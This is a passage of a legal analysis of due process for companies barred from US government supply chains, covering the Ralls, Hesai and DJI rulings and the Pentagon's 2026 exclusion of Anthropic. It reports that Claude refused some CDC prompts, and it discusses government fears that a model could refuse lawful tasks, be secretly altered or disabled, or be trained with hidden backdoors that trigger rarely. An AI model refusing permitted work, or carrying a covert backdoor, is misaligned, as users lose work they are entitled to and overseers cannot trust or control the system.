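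The D.C. Circuit's *Ralls Corporation v. Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States* (2014) extended the rule to business deals and to the President. Ralls, an American company with two Chinese owners, had bought four Oregon wind-farm projects in and around a restricted Navy airspace and bombing zone. It notified the committee of the purchase after learning that the Pentagon would otherwise do so. Ralls answered questions and gave a presentation, but by its account nobody told it what the concern was. President Obama then ordered it to sell the projects within 90 days. The government later conceded that other foreign-owned turbines stood near the same airspace.

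The government's lawyers said that these meetings were enough to satisfy due process. The D.C. Circuit disagreed, because Ralls "never had the opportunity to tailor its submission" to the government's concerns. A company that has to guess at those concerns may address the wrong ones. The court also rejected the argument that Ralls was not entitled to due process because it had bought its property knowing that the President might take it away. Under that argument, the government could avoid due process by announcing in advance that it might seize property.

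The ruling did not require the President to explain his thinking or disclose classified evidence, and CFIUS could provide the notice and hearing on his behalf. Mondaq's *US Government Produces Unclassified Documents in Litigation Regarding CFIUS Review* reports that the government later handed over unclassified documents. Ralls had already completed its purchase, so its property rights were secure under state law, but a buyer whose deal is still pending may have a weaker claim to notice and a hearing.

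### Hesai

Hesai makes lidar, the laser sensors that help cars see their surroundings. The Pentagon put it on the section 1260H list of Chinese military companies on January 31, 2024, and Hesai learned of this from the public announcement. In March it sent the Pentagon a detailed letter and a sworn declaration from its chief executive, and in May it sued. The trial judge refused to add the letter and declaration to the administrative record because they arrived after the decision and so could not have been part of the reason for it. Even an accurate rebuttal can therefore be useless in court if the company sends it after the decision.

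Days before a hearing in September, the Pentagon told the judge that it had new information. In October it took Hesai off the list and immediately put it back. The new decision relied on four of the statute's definitions of a contributor to China's military industry, up from one in the first. It added a separate finding that Hesai contributed to China's defense industrial base. Hesai saw none of the new material until the decision was final.

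In *Hesai Technology Co., Ltd v. U.S. Department of Defense* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia upheld the listing. Judge Paul Friedman didn't decide whether Hesai should have had notice, because he thought the lack of it had made no difference. The Pentagon had considered Hesai's letters before relisting it, and Hesai could not name any other evidence it would have sent. The parties mainly disagreed about what the statute meant, and Hesai could argue about that in court.

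The D.C. Circuit's *Hesai Technology Co., Ltd v. United States Department of Defense* (2026) reversed the district judge on August 18. Nobody disputed the stigma, and the "plus" came from laws that automatically bar listed companies from Pentagon and Homeland Security contracts and from some Energy Department support. The Pentagon objected that Hesai had not named one contract it wanted. The judges answered that losing the right to compete was what mattered, just as the woman in Wisconsin had not been asked to show that she planned to buy alcohol.

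The Pentagon's most serious argument was that a company warned of its listing might spin off assets, conceal its ownership or otherwise hide its ties to a foreign government. The D.C. Circuit held that the Pentagon had to explain in a "particularized" way how notice to Hesai would lead to such evasion, and it had not, though the court did not reject the general possibility. Hesai is publicly traded, and it had been on the list for months, so it already had reason to hide any such ties.

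That last point applies only to a company that already knows officials are targeting it. The Pentagon could argue more strongly when it is listing a private firm with a chain of shell companies for the first time, but it would still have to connect the risk to the firm's actual ownership records.

The judges also refused to treat the error as harmless. Courts often excuse a procedural mistake if the person complaining can't show that it changed anything. The D.C. Circuit had declined to excuse the mistakes in the Iranian cases, and it applied the same reasoning here. When an agency skips the required procedure altogether, the court won't excuse the error if there is any uncertainty about its effect. Hesai's old letters did not remove that uncertainty, because they answered the first decision, and the second relied on new grounds.

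The appeals court's rule seems better than Friedman's approach, which asks a company to prove what it would have said about evidence it hadn't seen, to an official who has by then publicly committed to an answer. His approach would also give agencies little reason to provide notice at all. But Friedman was right that a remand wastes everybody's time if it leads to the same listing for the same reasons, and under the appeals court's rule some companies will win cases without having anything useful to add.

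A FASCSA order against an AI supplier would probably also meet the stigma-plus test, because it too bars a named company from a category of government contracts.

### DJI's different argument

Four days earlier, the same judge, Bradley Garcia, had written an opinion rejecting the drone maker DJI's due-process claim about the same list. DJI had also received no advance notice. But the D.C. Circuit's *SZ DJI Technology Co., Ltd. v. United States Department of Defense* (2026) found that DJI had argued only the second version of stigma-plus, in which the label nearly destroys the business. DJI had mentioned that it could not contract with the Pentagon but had not developed the point, so the judges treated it as forfeited.

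DJI had little chance on the theory it did argue. It had lost a major contractor and another large client, and several states had banned their agencies from using its drones. But DJI said it was still the market leader after several years on the list, and the court cited testimony that it had 90 percent of the global consumer market. The judges contrasted DJI with a dairy company that made almost all its sales to the government and effectively went out of business when officials said it lacked integrity.

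The two rulings therefore don't conflict. DJI faces the same contract bans that Hesai relied on to win its case, but it lost on this point because of how its lawyers framed the appeal. A large AI developer with millions of private customers would face the same difficulty if it relied only on lost business, so it would do better to cite the contracts that the law now forbids it to seek.

DJI did win its argument about the lack of a public rationale for the finding that it contributes to China's defense industry. The trial judge had upheld that finding by relying on the government's legal briefs and other parts of the report, without reading the classified version. The D.C. Circuit held that judges may not do this. Under the *Chenery* principle, which dates from the 1940s, they must judge an agency's decision by the reasons the agency gave and cannot substitute better ones of their own.

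### What the statutes add

The Constitution sets the minimum process a company must get, and Congress can require more. Under section 4713 of the U.S. Code, the notice must tell the supplier about the recommendation against it and the information behind it, as far as national security and law enforcement interests allow. The supplier then has 30 days to reply before the agency head decides. With Federal Acquisition Security Council orders, the supplier replies after the council's recommendation but before the final decision, so the reply can still affect that decision.

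The exception for law enforcement interests could cover unclassified material. But the constitutional cases require officials to hand over the unclassified evidence they rely on, so an agency that used the exception to withhold an ordinary police report might comply with the statute and still lose in court. Both notices also go only to the supplier. An agency office that depends on Lantern, or a contractor that must remove it, has no equivalent right to object before the order.

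The Commerce Department's initial determination is a more detailed warning. In it, Commerce explains why the product appears to pose an unacceptable risk and what it proposes to do, but leaves out classified information. The company then has 30 days to dispute the facts or propose mitigation. It can also ask for a meeting, which Commerce may refuse. Kaspersky responded to its initial determination before the 2024 ban, but the response did not change the result.

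A company placed on the Entity List can respond only after it is listed. The listing appears in the Federal Register with a short reason, and the company may then write to the End-User Review Committee to request removal. The government has a good reason to give no warning, since a foreign buyer with a month's notice could stockpile the chips that the listing is meant to deny it. Many listed companies also have no property or presence in the United States and so may have no due-process rights. These reasons explain the lack of warning better than they explain the weak review afterward, in which the company must persuade every department on the committee that listed it and cannot appeal to anyone outside.

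Sections 1260H and 3252 don't require notice to the company. *Hesai* now supplies that requirement for section 1260H. Since December 2024, the Pentagon has also had to publish a justification for each company on the unclassified list, and it did so with its June 2026 list. Under section 3252, an official can complete every step that the U.S. Code requires without contacting the supplier. The supplier would have to rely on the Constitution, as Anthropic did after the Pentagon used section 3252 against it.

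| Procedure | Before the decision | After the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Section 4713, ordinary route | Notice and 30 days to reply | Petition to the D.C. Circuit |
| Section 4713, urgent route | Nothing guaranteed | Notice and reply as soon as practicable; petition to the D.C. Circuit |
| Council orders | Notice of the recommendation and 30 days to reply | Petition to the D.C. Circuit |
| Commerce technology rules | Initial determination and 30 days to reply | Lawsuit in a federal district court |
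| CFIUS | Unclassified evidence and a chance to answer, at least for completed deals | D.C. Circuit, but not for the President's findings |
| Entity List | Nothing | Written request for removal; very limited court review |
| Section 1260H | Unclassified evidence and a chance to answer, since *Hesai* | Lawsuit in a federal district court |
| Section 3252 | Nothing in the statute | No court review under the statute if the Secretary limits disclosure |

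### Evidence the company can't see

None of these rights covers classified evidence. Judges are reluctant to second-guess what officials keep secret because, as the D.C. Circuit has explained, a document that looks harmless to a judge may "make all too much sense to a foreign counterintelligence specialist", who could infer from it how the United States gets its information. If the Harbor Service learned about Tidewell's part-owner from a clerk at the shipping line, even the date of the report might identify the clerk.

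An unclassified summary is the least risky form of disclosure. It poses little danger to the source, requires no special lawyers, and can be enough for a company to find an obvious mistake. But the agency writes the summary and may leave out details the company would need to recognize a false accusation. The D.C. Circuit's *People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran v. United States Department of State* (2010) shows how little a summary can contain. The group had asked the State Department to revoke its designation, saying it had renounced violence and given up its weapons. The department refused, then gave the group 20 heavily redacted pages that referred to 33 exhibits, many of them also redacted.

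The department then declassified more material while the case was in court, some of it on the day the group's opening brief was due. The material included an allegation that the group had trained women for suicide attacks in the Iraqi city of Karbala. The group called the allegation implausible, but it could say so only to judges whose job was not to find facts. The department argued that declassifying documents within its 180-day deadline was extremely difficult. The D.C. Circuit replied, "Time constraints, however, cannot override constitutional constraints."

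Agencies can also show the classified evidence privately to a judge. This protects the source and discourages bluffing, since an official who claims to have secret proof may have to produce it. It is much less effective at catching honest mistakes. A judge who reads that Lantern sends data to a foreign server may not know that the server belongs to a weather service, and no one present has a reason to say so. In DJI's case, the trial judge had not read the secret explanation.

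Another option is to let the company's lawyer see the evidence if the lawyer has a security clearance. *Litigators of the Week* (Todd, 2026), based on interviews with the winning lawyers in both cases, reports that one of DJI's lawyers has a top-secret clearance and that the team asked for access on that basis. The D.C. Circuit left the trial judge free to decide whether DJI or its lawyers should have some form of access. A cleared lawyer can spot gaps in the logic and press the judge about weak sources, but can't ask the client's engineers what a log entry means, which may be the question that matters in a dispute about software. Each extra reader adds some risk of a leak. The executive branch also decides who gets a clearance, so the company's access depends partly on its opponent.

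Britain uses special advocates, security-cleared lawyers whom the state appoints to represent a person's interests in closed hearings. The advocate can talk freely with the person before seeing the secret material but generally not afterward. This lets the judge hear the other side without requiring the government to trust a lawyer the company chose. But the advocate often lacks facts that only the client knows, and the hearing can look more balanced than it was. American procurement law has no equivalent. Having AI engineers on the advocate's staff would partly make up for the missing facts, because they could answer many questions about a model's behavior without the client's help.

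The D.C. Circuit left open whether a decision that relies critically on undisclosed classified evidence can ever satisfy due process. In the earlier terrorism cases, the unclassified evidence had been enough by itself. Judge Karen Henderson wrote separately that precedent had settled the question in the government's favor, and that the classified part of the file supported the designation. She agreed to send the case back only because she couldn't tell whether the Secretary had relied on that part.

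The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, went further in 2012. It held that the Treasury had violated an Oregon charity's rights by failing to consider giving it an unclassified summary or letting a lawyer with security clearance see the classified material, although it found the error harmless. This approach has much to recommend it, because it requires officials to consider safer forms of disclosure without forcing them to reveal any particular secret.

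### Acting first and listening afterward

Sometimes even a short warning would give the company time to do harm. The Supreme Court once allowed officials to seize a yacht without notice because the owner could have sailed it away. The D.C. Circuit let the State Department close a Palestinian information office in Washington without a prior hearing because foreign relations can change quickly. In the Iranian Council's case, the D.C. Circuit turned this into a general exception. The government may postpone notice if it makes "a showing of particularized need", which means explaining why warning this organization at this time would do harm, rather than invoking national security in general.

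For an AI system, such a reason might be that the supplier can change the product remotely. If the Harbor Service suspects that Tidewell is hiding a back door in Lantern, a 30-day notice gives the company time to remove the evidence in an ordinary update. This is a better argument than the one the Pentagon made about Hesai, because it is specific about what the company would do and how. There is also a narrower solution, which is for the Service to preserve a copy of Lantern, disconnect the system from the supplier and send the notice the next morning.

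When an agency uses section 4713's urgent route, the U.S. Code requires it to promptly consider the reply the supplier sends afterwards and make "any appropriate modifications". The same official, the agency head, decides whether the case was urgent, when the emergency has passed and whether the reply justifies a change.

Aviation law handles the same problem with quick review by a separate agency. The Federal Aviation Administration can revoke a pilot's license immediately if it finds an emergency. The pilot then has 48 hours to ask the National Transportation Safety Board to review that finding, and the board has five days to answer. It must decide the whole appeal within 60 days.

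The pilot has to move quickly as well. The D.C. Circuit recalled in *Ralls* that one pilot, Armstrong, waited 79 days before asking a court to review the emergency finding. The board had upheld the revocation by the time the judges could rule, so they dismissed his challenge as moot. An AI version of this process would need a board with people who can test models, and it would not suit cases in which the evidence is too secret to leave the intelligence agencies. For most suspected faults in a product like Lantern, five days should be enough for an outsider to decide whether the system must stay off during the appeal.

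### What judges will decide

Judges are more willing to enforce procedure than to question whether something is dangerous. In the first People's Mojahedin case, in 1999, the D.C. Circuit agreed to review whether the group was foreign and engaged in terrorism, but not whether it threatened national security. The judges thought they were not competent to decide that question.

Congress can narrow review further. The CFIUS statute bars courts from reviewing the President's actions and findings, and the government argued that this bar covered the President's choice about how much to tell Ralls. The D.C. Circuit held that it covered only the final decision. Courts require clear and convincing evidence that Congress intended to bar constitutional claims before they read a statute that way. The export-control rules contain a similar restriction, which Wang, in a law review article on court review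 of CFIUS, calls a "Judicial Review Ban". A company on the Entity List therefore can't challenge the agency's reasoning in the ordinary way, but by the logic of *Ralls* it may still be able to bring a constitutional claim.

FASCSA is more generous, giving a supplier 60 days to challenge an exclusion directly in the D.C. Circuit. The court can set the exclusion aside if it is arbitrary, exceeds the official's legal power, violates the Constitution or required procedures, or lacks substantial support in the record. Skipping the trial court saves time, but the judges work from the agency's file, without witnesses or demonstrations by the company's engineers.

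Evidence is "substantial" if a reasonable person could accept it as enough to support the conclusion, which is a lower standard than it sounds. The Pentagon relied largely on a news article to find that DJI was receiving Chinese government assistance. The article reported that a Chinese planning agency had recognized DJI as one of 1,636 national technology centers and that such centers get tax breaks and subsidies. DJI objected that being eligible for benefits didn't prove it had received any. The D.C. Circuit found the Pentagon's inference reasonable and gave no weight to DJI's denial because it appeared only in its lawyers' brief.

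DJI also asked why the Pentagon hadn't listed Volkswagen, Nissan and Nokia Bell, which it said had the same recognition and made products with military uses. Agencies must explain why they treat similar cases differently, but the D.C. Circuit applied this rule only to cases an agency has considered. Otherwise, the Pentagon would have to investigate every comparable company before it could list one. This limit on paperwork is sensible, but it also makes it hard for Tidewell to complain that three rival products have the same fault if the Harbor Service never looked at them.

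Courts' deference to the executive is reasonable, both because the executive has more expertise and because judges don't have to answer for an attack that follows a mistaken ruling. As a result, court review works well against an agency that withheld its evidence from the company or gave no reasons, but much less well against one that followed the required steps and reached a poor conclusion. A company that wants to dispute the technical facts has its best chance before the official decides.

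Winning in court may not lift the ban either. The D.C. Circuit sent Hesai's case back to the Pentagon without canceling the listing, as it had in the Iranian cases, because of the security interests the government asserted. This avoids readmitting a dangerous supplier because of a procedural error, but the company suffers the effects of the government's error until it is corrected. Three days after the Hesai ruling, Todd reported that Hesai and DJI were still on the list.

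The People's Mojahedin waited much longer. After the 2001 ruling, the State Department let the group respond to the unclassified evidence and then designated it again. The D.C. Circuit (2003) upheld that decision, and the D.C. Circuit (2004) rejected another petition by the National Council. In 2010 the court found that the department had again failed to show the group its evidence in time, but again left the designation in place. Two years later the Secretary had still not made a new decision, so the court gave her four months to act. The group came off the list in September 2012.

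## What happened when the Pentagon excluded Anthropic?

On March 3, 2026, the Pentagon excluded Anthropic under both section 3252 and section 4713. Only section 4713 cases go straight to the D.C. Circuit, so Anthropic had to sue in two places. Judge Lin in San Francisco ruled for the company on August 27, and the D.C. Circuit ruled for the Pentagon on September 25. Both courts considered the same officials, the same memo and mostly the same facts.

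### From a contract term to an ultimatum

American defense and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a version for national-security customers, through other companies' platforms. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the Pentagon vetted Anthropic for 18 months before giving it a top-secret facility clearance, and in July 2025 the two signed an agreement worth up to $200 million.

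Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon were looser than its terms for the public. They allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. But they always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which Claude could pick a target and launch a strike without a human decision.

In the fall of 2025, Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon platform. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to drop every restriction and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on autonomous killing and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous killing, and that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that lawmakers did not anticipate when they wrote existing law. The Pentagon could test the claim about reliability. It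 responded to the claim about surveillance, which is a view about where the law falls short, by saying that the law should set the limit.

Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, negotiated for the Pentagon, trading draft language with Amodei by email from December 4 to March 4. On January 9, Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. The demand was therefore not created specifically for Anthropic, though Anthropic was the company that publicly refused it.

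Two incidents later became evidence. In 2025, the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), and Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem. An Anthropic executive, whom the Pentagon has not named, later spoke to a defense software vendor about Claude's use in a military operation. Michael described the remark as questioning whether the use was proper. The record doesn't show whether the executive doubted Claude's abilities or the ethics of the operation. Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection.

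On February 24, Hegseth met Amodei in person. According to Anthropic's head of policy, whose account the government did not dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities", called the company's concerns "understandable", and said nothing about the models being insecure. He then gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept the term. If it refused, he would label it a supply-chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits. Amodei refused publicly on February 26, writing that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree. He had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

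### Two posts and a four-page memo

At 3:47 p.m. on Friday, February 27, before the deadline, President Trump posted an order for every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, but gave the Pentagon and some others six months to phase it out. He called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY". About an hour later, Hegseth posted that he was directing the Pentagon to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and announced the ban on contractors' dealings with it. He accused the company of "arrogance and betrayal" and said the decision was final.

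Agencies obeyed within hours, before anyone had written a finding that the company posed a risk. The Office of Personnel Management blocked Claude, and State Department staff were told to cancel everything with Anthropic "[p]er POTUS".

Michael wrote one the following Monday, March 2. In four pages, he warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behavior during a military operation if it felt someone had crossed its red lines. He also warned that the model could "drift" as Anthropic fed it new data, and that the Pentagon would be running a black box that might contain hidden biases or backdoors.

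He said the risk rose when Anthropic insisted on limits beyond those in the law, and again when it asked for an approval role in operational decisions. It rose further, he said, when the company became "increasingly hostile" in the press and when the executive questioned the operation. Michael later explained that the "approval role" came from a December 4 meeting, where Anthropic suggested the Pentagon could call the company in real time to request an exception to a red line. Anthropic may have meant to offer flexibility, but a commander would reasonably take it to mean having to call a supplier for permission.

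On March 3, the Pentagon's acquisition chief and chief information officer jointly recommended the exclusion, and Hegseth signed it. Anthropic received notice by email the next day, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a news site's account of the appeals court's opinion. That same morning, Michael emailed Amodei about their latest draft contract: "I think we are very close here." The exclusion took effect immediately, and the company had 30 days to ask for reconsideration. Later that week, the chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

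Anthropic sued on March 9 without having seen Michael's memo. It received the determination itself on March 19, according to its *Brief of Petitioner* (2026). The government eventually filed its whole record on Lin's public docket, so it had no secrets to protect by withholding its grounds from the company.

### The government's best case

A military has to know that its tools will work when someone gives a lawful order. Thayer, who filed the only outside brief supporting the Pentagon in the D.C. Circuit, accepts that a company may criticize the government and turn down its business. He objects to a company becoming a critical supplier while keeping control over lawful uses. Elected officials, unlike Amodei, answer to voters for how the country fights. The two restrictions would also be hard to apply under pressure, because lawyers could argue for weeks about when surveillance becomes "mass"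 surveillance.

The concern extends beyond the contract to how Claude itself behaves. The D.C. Circuit noted that Anthropic trains Claude on a constitution, a document of principles that includes balancing helpfulness against avoiding harm. A model that weighs harms for itself might refuse a lawful task that neither the contract nor the Pentagon's tests had covered. At the argument in May, Judge Gregory Katsas said that even leaving aside any worry about a remote kill switch, the Pentagon would still be concerned because "[t]he model is unpredictable", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026).

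The government singled out Anthropic among the makers of equally opaque models because it didn't trust the company. The government's lawyer, Sharon Swingle, told the judges that there was a "very real prospect of new red lines". Anthropic replaces each Claude model with an entirely new one, so the Pentagon would have to trust the company again with every upgrade. In its filings before Lin, the government argued that Anthropic could secretly build its moral judgments into a future model. At the July hearing, which the legal journalist Parloff live-posted, the government also raised the possibility of undisclosed guardrails.

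### Anthropic's best case

Anthropic's usage policy for the Pentagon was only a contract. The company could not see the Pentagon's prompts and had no technical way to enforce the policy. Its head of public sector stated under oath that Anthropic cannot access, change or shut down a model once the Pentagon has installed it, and that an installed model doesn't change on its own. A safety monitor in Claude Gov scores prompts for risk, but it can't interfere with the model, and Anthropic can't see the scores.

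The Pentagon also decides when to start using a new model. First, the Pentagon and outside cloud companies test the model on prompts that resemble the real work. Anthropic doesn't run or supervise these tests. The government produced no evidence contradicting any of this, and never claimed that its own audit for malicious intrusions had found anything.

Michael's position changed as the evidence came in. In a declaration on March 17, he said Anthropic was reasonably likely to alter or shut off Claude before or during an operation. His second declaration, a week later, discussed only the risk from updates. The government's lawyers later wrote that real-time access was "not DoW's true concern", although it had been the main danger in the memo.

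This evidence rules out a kill switch, but it is weaker against a hidden flaw in the next model. Testers learn how a model behaves on the prompts they try, and a developer could in principle train it to misbehave only in some rare situation. Any AI company could do that, though, and the Pentagon was still buying from others. Unlike them, Anthropic had a motive, because it had publicly committed to preventing certain uses. But it had pursued that aim by refusing openly and offering to leave, whereas a company planning sabotage would presumably have signed the contract.

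Fifteen outside briefs in the D.C. Circuit supported Anthropic. They came from retired military officers, Catholic theologians, former Defense Secretary Leon Panetta and employees of its rivals OpenAI and Google, among others. Gibson Dunn (2026) filed one for 149 former judges, who argued that ordinary judicial review has no exception for national security. In Lin's court, trade associations described "contracts terminated, partnerships frozen, workflows thrown into disarray" at companies outside the dispute. The number of briefs proves little about the law, but so many former defense officials would be unlikely to support a company they thought endangered troops.

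### What counts as a supply-chain risk

Much of the split between the courts comes from the different wording of the two statutes. Lin read section 3252, which refers to an "adversary", as aimed at covert acts such as hidden code. The Pentagon's own 2012 instructions described the threat as coming from foreign intelligence, terrorists or "other hostile elements".

Section 4713's looser list of acts runs from sabotage to "otherwise manipulate", and one effect it covers is to "deny" a product's use. Judge Katsas wrote the D.C. Circuit's majority opinion, which Judge Rao joined. CCIA reports that they read "manipulate" to mean skillfully arrange, operate or control, and "deny" to mean decline to grant or allow. Neither definition requires a bad motive, so training Claude to refuse a task the Pentagon wants done is enough to meet them.

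The text partly supports each side. Congress put "maliciously" before only one verb in the list, which suggests that the others don't require malice. But judges often read a catch-all phrase like "otherwise manipulate" in light of the words before it, and this list begins with "sabotage", which suggests that the manipulation must also be hostile.

Judge Karen Henderson took the narrower view in her dissent, concluding from the wording and legislative history that Congress meant to stop "nefarious actors" from committing subversive acts by deception. On the majority's definition, she wrote, a contractor that can and will enforce a limit the Pentagon considers unreasonable poses "not only a risk but a certainty" of manipulation. (Krumins and Ligon say she argued that Anthropic did fit the definition, which is the reverse of her position.) Since she and the majority were reading the same statute,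 the difference between sections 3252 and 4713 can't fully explain the disagreement.

Suppose Tidewell trains Lantern never to select crew members for questioning, and advertises this. If the majority is right, Tidewell becomes a possible security risk as soon as the Harbor Service decides it wants Lantern to select them. The agency would still have to find that excluding Tidewell was necessary and that no milder measure would be enough. The broad definition is much less worrying if judges enforce those requirements strictly.

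### Whether the record supported the exclusion

Lin found that Hegseth's papers included the required sentence ruling out less intrusive measures, but no discussion of any alternative. His six letters to congressional committees should have included that discussion, but they were identical and also lacked it. The obvious alternative was to stop buying Claude and accept Amodei's offer of help with the move. The government answered that this would not keep Claude out of subcontractors' work. That is a fair concern, but Michael hadn't raised it in the memo, and Lin pointed to existing rules that restrict subcontracts with barred companies.

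The Pentagon had also broken its own regulation. Congress had dropped the risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence from section 3252, but the regulation still calls for it. Michael explained that his office had taken over supply-chain assessments for AI after a reorganization. That may be true, but it left the assessment to the man negotiating the contract. Lin refused to treat these errors as harmless, because she could not rule out that better information would have changed Hegseth's mind.

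She then found that the stated reasons were a pretext. Michael produced the factual basis one business day after Hegseth announced the result. Officials wrote every document supporting the designation on March 2 or 3 or during the lawsuit, except for a contractor's preliminary report dated two days after Hegseth's threat. The Supreme Court accepted in an earlier case that an official may prefer an outcome before the review begins, but the agency in that case had spent six weeks reconsidering. Lin also thought that Michael's March 4 email made little sense if he believed Anthropic was an unacceptable threat.

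Afterward, in April, the government began working with Anthropic on using Mythos, a new model, to defend software against attack. According to news reports in Lin's record, the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, was deploying it. This makes a fear of deliberate sabotage harder to believe. It doesn't prove that the concern was fake, because the government could trust a supplier with defensive research and still keep its products out of weapons.

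The D.C. Circuit's majority found "ample support" for the exclusion in three facts: Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude, those restrictions had stopped government users' tasks "[o]n more than one occasion", and a dispute had arisen over an overseas military operation. These facts are accurate but support the exclusion somewhat less than they seem to. When Claude stopped the CDC's tasks, the agency was using the commercial version rather than Claude Gov, and Amodei had told the Pentagon before the exclusion that Anthropic did not object to the operation.

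Lin and the majority disagree about the evidence largely because they disagree about the definition. The majority's three facts support a risk that Claude may decline a lawful task, but nothing in the file supports a risk of covert sabotage. The rule on less intrusive measures, however, is almost the same in both statutes, so the definition can't explain why Lin rejected a bare assertion while the majority upheld the exclusion. The majority gave "more deference" to the Pentagon on national security assessments. When the same three judges refused to suspend the exclusion in April, they had contrasted the "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to Anthropic with the danger of managing the Pentagon's AI purchases during a war.

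### Punishment for speech or refusal of a contract

The First Amendment applied equally in both cases. A company that alleges retaliation must show that its speech was a substantial reason for what the government did to it. The government can still win by showing that it would have acted the same way without the speech.

Lin relied heavily on the government's own words. The President and Hegseth had attacked Anthropic's ideology and rhetoric, and Michael had cited the company's statements to the press as a reason for the higher risk. The Pentagon had worked under the same two restrictions for two years while praising Anthropic and giving it security clearances. No official had mentioned a supply-chain risk until the dispute became public. The announcements came the day after Amodei publicly refused.

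The government replied that a quiet refusal would have led to the same assessment. Lin found this hard to reconcile with the government's other argument, that Anthropic might secretly alter a model whatever the contract permitted. If that were true, accepting the Pentagon's term would not have removed the risk. The government's lawyer would not answer yes or no when she asked whether ending a contract solely to stop criticism of the President would be unconstitutional.

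Courts give the government more leeway when it acts as a customer than when it regulates. Lin held that barring contractors from unrelated business with Anthropic went far beyond a customer's choice, and that Anthropic would win even under the more lenient test.

The D.C. Circuit's majority concluded that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused an essential contract term, not because the company favored more regulation of AI. The judges had leaned this way in an April order, excerpted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026), where they described the refusal as the impetus for the determination. The February 24 meeting supports their conclusion, because Hegseth demanded there that Anthropic accept a term and didn't ask it to stop speaking out.

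The courts differed partly because they were reviewing different actions. Lin was also judging the President's government-wide ban and Hegseth's boycott, and the only explanations given for those at the time were two angry posts. The D.C. Circuit was judging only the section 4713 exclusion, but that exclusion also came out of Michael's memo, which complained about the press. Anthropic's refusal fully explains why the Pentagon would stop doing business with it, but it doesn't explain as well why Hegseth chose a public label instead of quietly ending the contract. On that point, Lin's argument is stronger.

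### Notice, and whether the ruling fits *Hesai*

Lin held that the Pentagon owed Anthropic a warning and a chance to reply before it acted. She relied on *Hesai*, which the D.C. Circuit had decided nine days earlier. Anthropic knew that the Pentagon disliked its terms, but nobody had told the company that the case against it rested on its supposed ability to disable Claude. The government argued that reconsideration afterward was enough. Lin saw no emergency that justified making Anthropic wait to reply, since the installed models were static and the Pentagon controlled when new ones arrived.

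The D.C. Circuit's majority held that the Pentagon had satisfied due process because it "promptly notified the company" of the exclusion and its rationale, and then let the company contest them. The Pentagon had used section 4713's urgent route, which allows it to exclude a company before hearing its objections. The Pentagon then took about three months to reconsider the exclusion. On June 4, more than two weeks after oral argument, Anthropic told the judges that it had received the decision, and the exclusion remained in place. The court then took up a second petition from Anthropic together with the first.

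A different panel of judges on the same court decided *Hesai*, and one panel normally can't overrule another. The judges in Anthropic's case very likely knew about the ruling. The docket shows that Anthropic sent them a letter about new legal authority on August 19, the day after *Hesai*.

The two decisions can be reconciled. Congress included an exception for urgent cases in section 4713 but not in section 1260H, the law behind Hesai's listing. The Pentagon was using Claude during an active conflict, and uncertainty about whether software will work is a more immediate problem than a sensor maker's ties to Chinese industry. Hegseth had also threatened Amodei with the designation in person, while Hesai learned of its first listing from a public announcement.

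But the Constitution is the source of the requirement in *Hesai* that the government give a specific reason for skipping advance notice, so a statute can't weaken it. Anthropic could not tamper with the installed models, and Hegseth had already given up any surprise by announcing the decision publicly. He had also allowed six months to remove Claude, which left ample time for a 30-day reply period, and the Pentagon could have temporarily stopped new purchases during those 30 days. The two rulings are consistent only if an official's finding of urgency gets far more deference than the *Hesai* judges gave to the Pentagon's fear of evasion.

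Unlike the *Hesai* judges, who left the listing in place, Lin canceled the section 3252 designation. She did so because she had found substantive as well as procedural errors, and because the government showed no harm from the five months her earlier injunction had been in force. But she rejected Anthropic's claim that the President had exceeded his powers, along with claims against agencies that had taken no final action.

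### The rehearing request and the other appeal

Lin's ruling for Anthropic in California lifted the government-wide ban, the contractor boycott and the designation under section 3252, but the exclusion under section 4713 still stands. The Pentagon can therefore keep Claude out of its own systems and the work contractors do for it, while other agencies can buy Claude.

On October 13, Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, before either the same panel or the full court. It argued that the majority had given the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of bad motive, and that the decision conflicts with the court's earlier rulings, as Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) reports. It also argued that the Secretary had skipped the notice Congress required.

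The court had not announced a decision by November 20, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would take the case. He cited three major cases since 2018 in which the full court had reversed panels that sided with the executive. Full-court rehearings are rare, so three examples are weak evidence, but an apparent conflict with a month-old precedent is one of the usual reasons for granting a rehearing.

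The government appealed Lin's preliminary injunction to the Ninth Circuit on April 2. When she ruled in August, that appeal was on hold at both sides' request until the D.C. Circuit decided its case. Even if the Ninth Circuit fully agreed with Lin, it could not lift the section 4713 exclusion, because only the D.C. Circuit can review it.

### The safeguards, step by step

The disputed technical claim was that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude after the Pentagon had installed it. Each of these safeguards was a chance to catch the mistake.

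1. **Checking with the engineers.** Pentagon staff and cloud companies already tested each Claude model before use, and section 3252 required Hegseth to consult relevant officials. The joint recommendation mentions consultation, but Michael didn't discuss the testing in his memo. The people who installed Claude could probably have corrected the claim within a day, without any notice to Anthropic.
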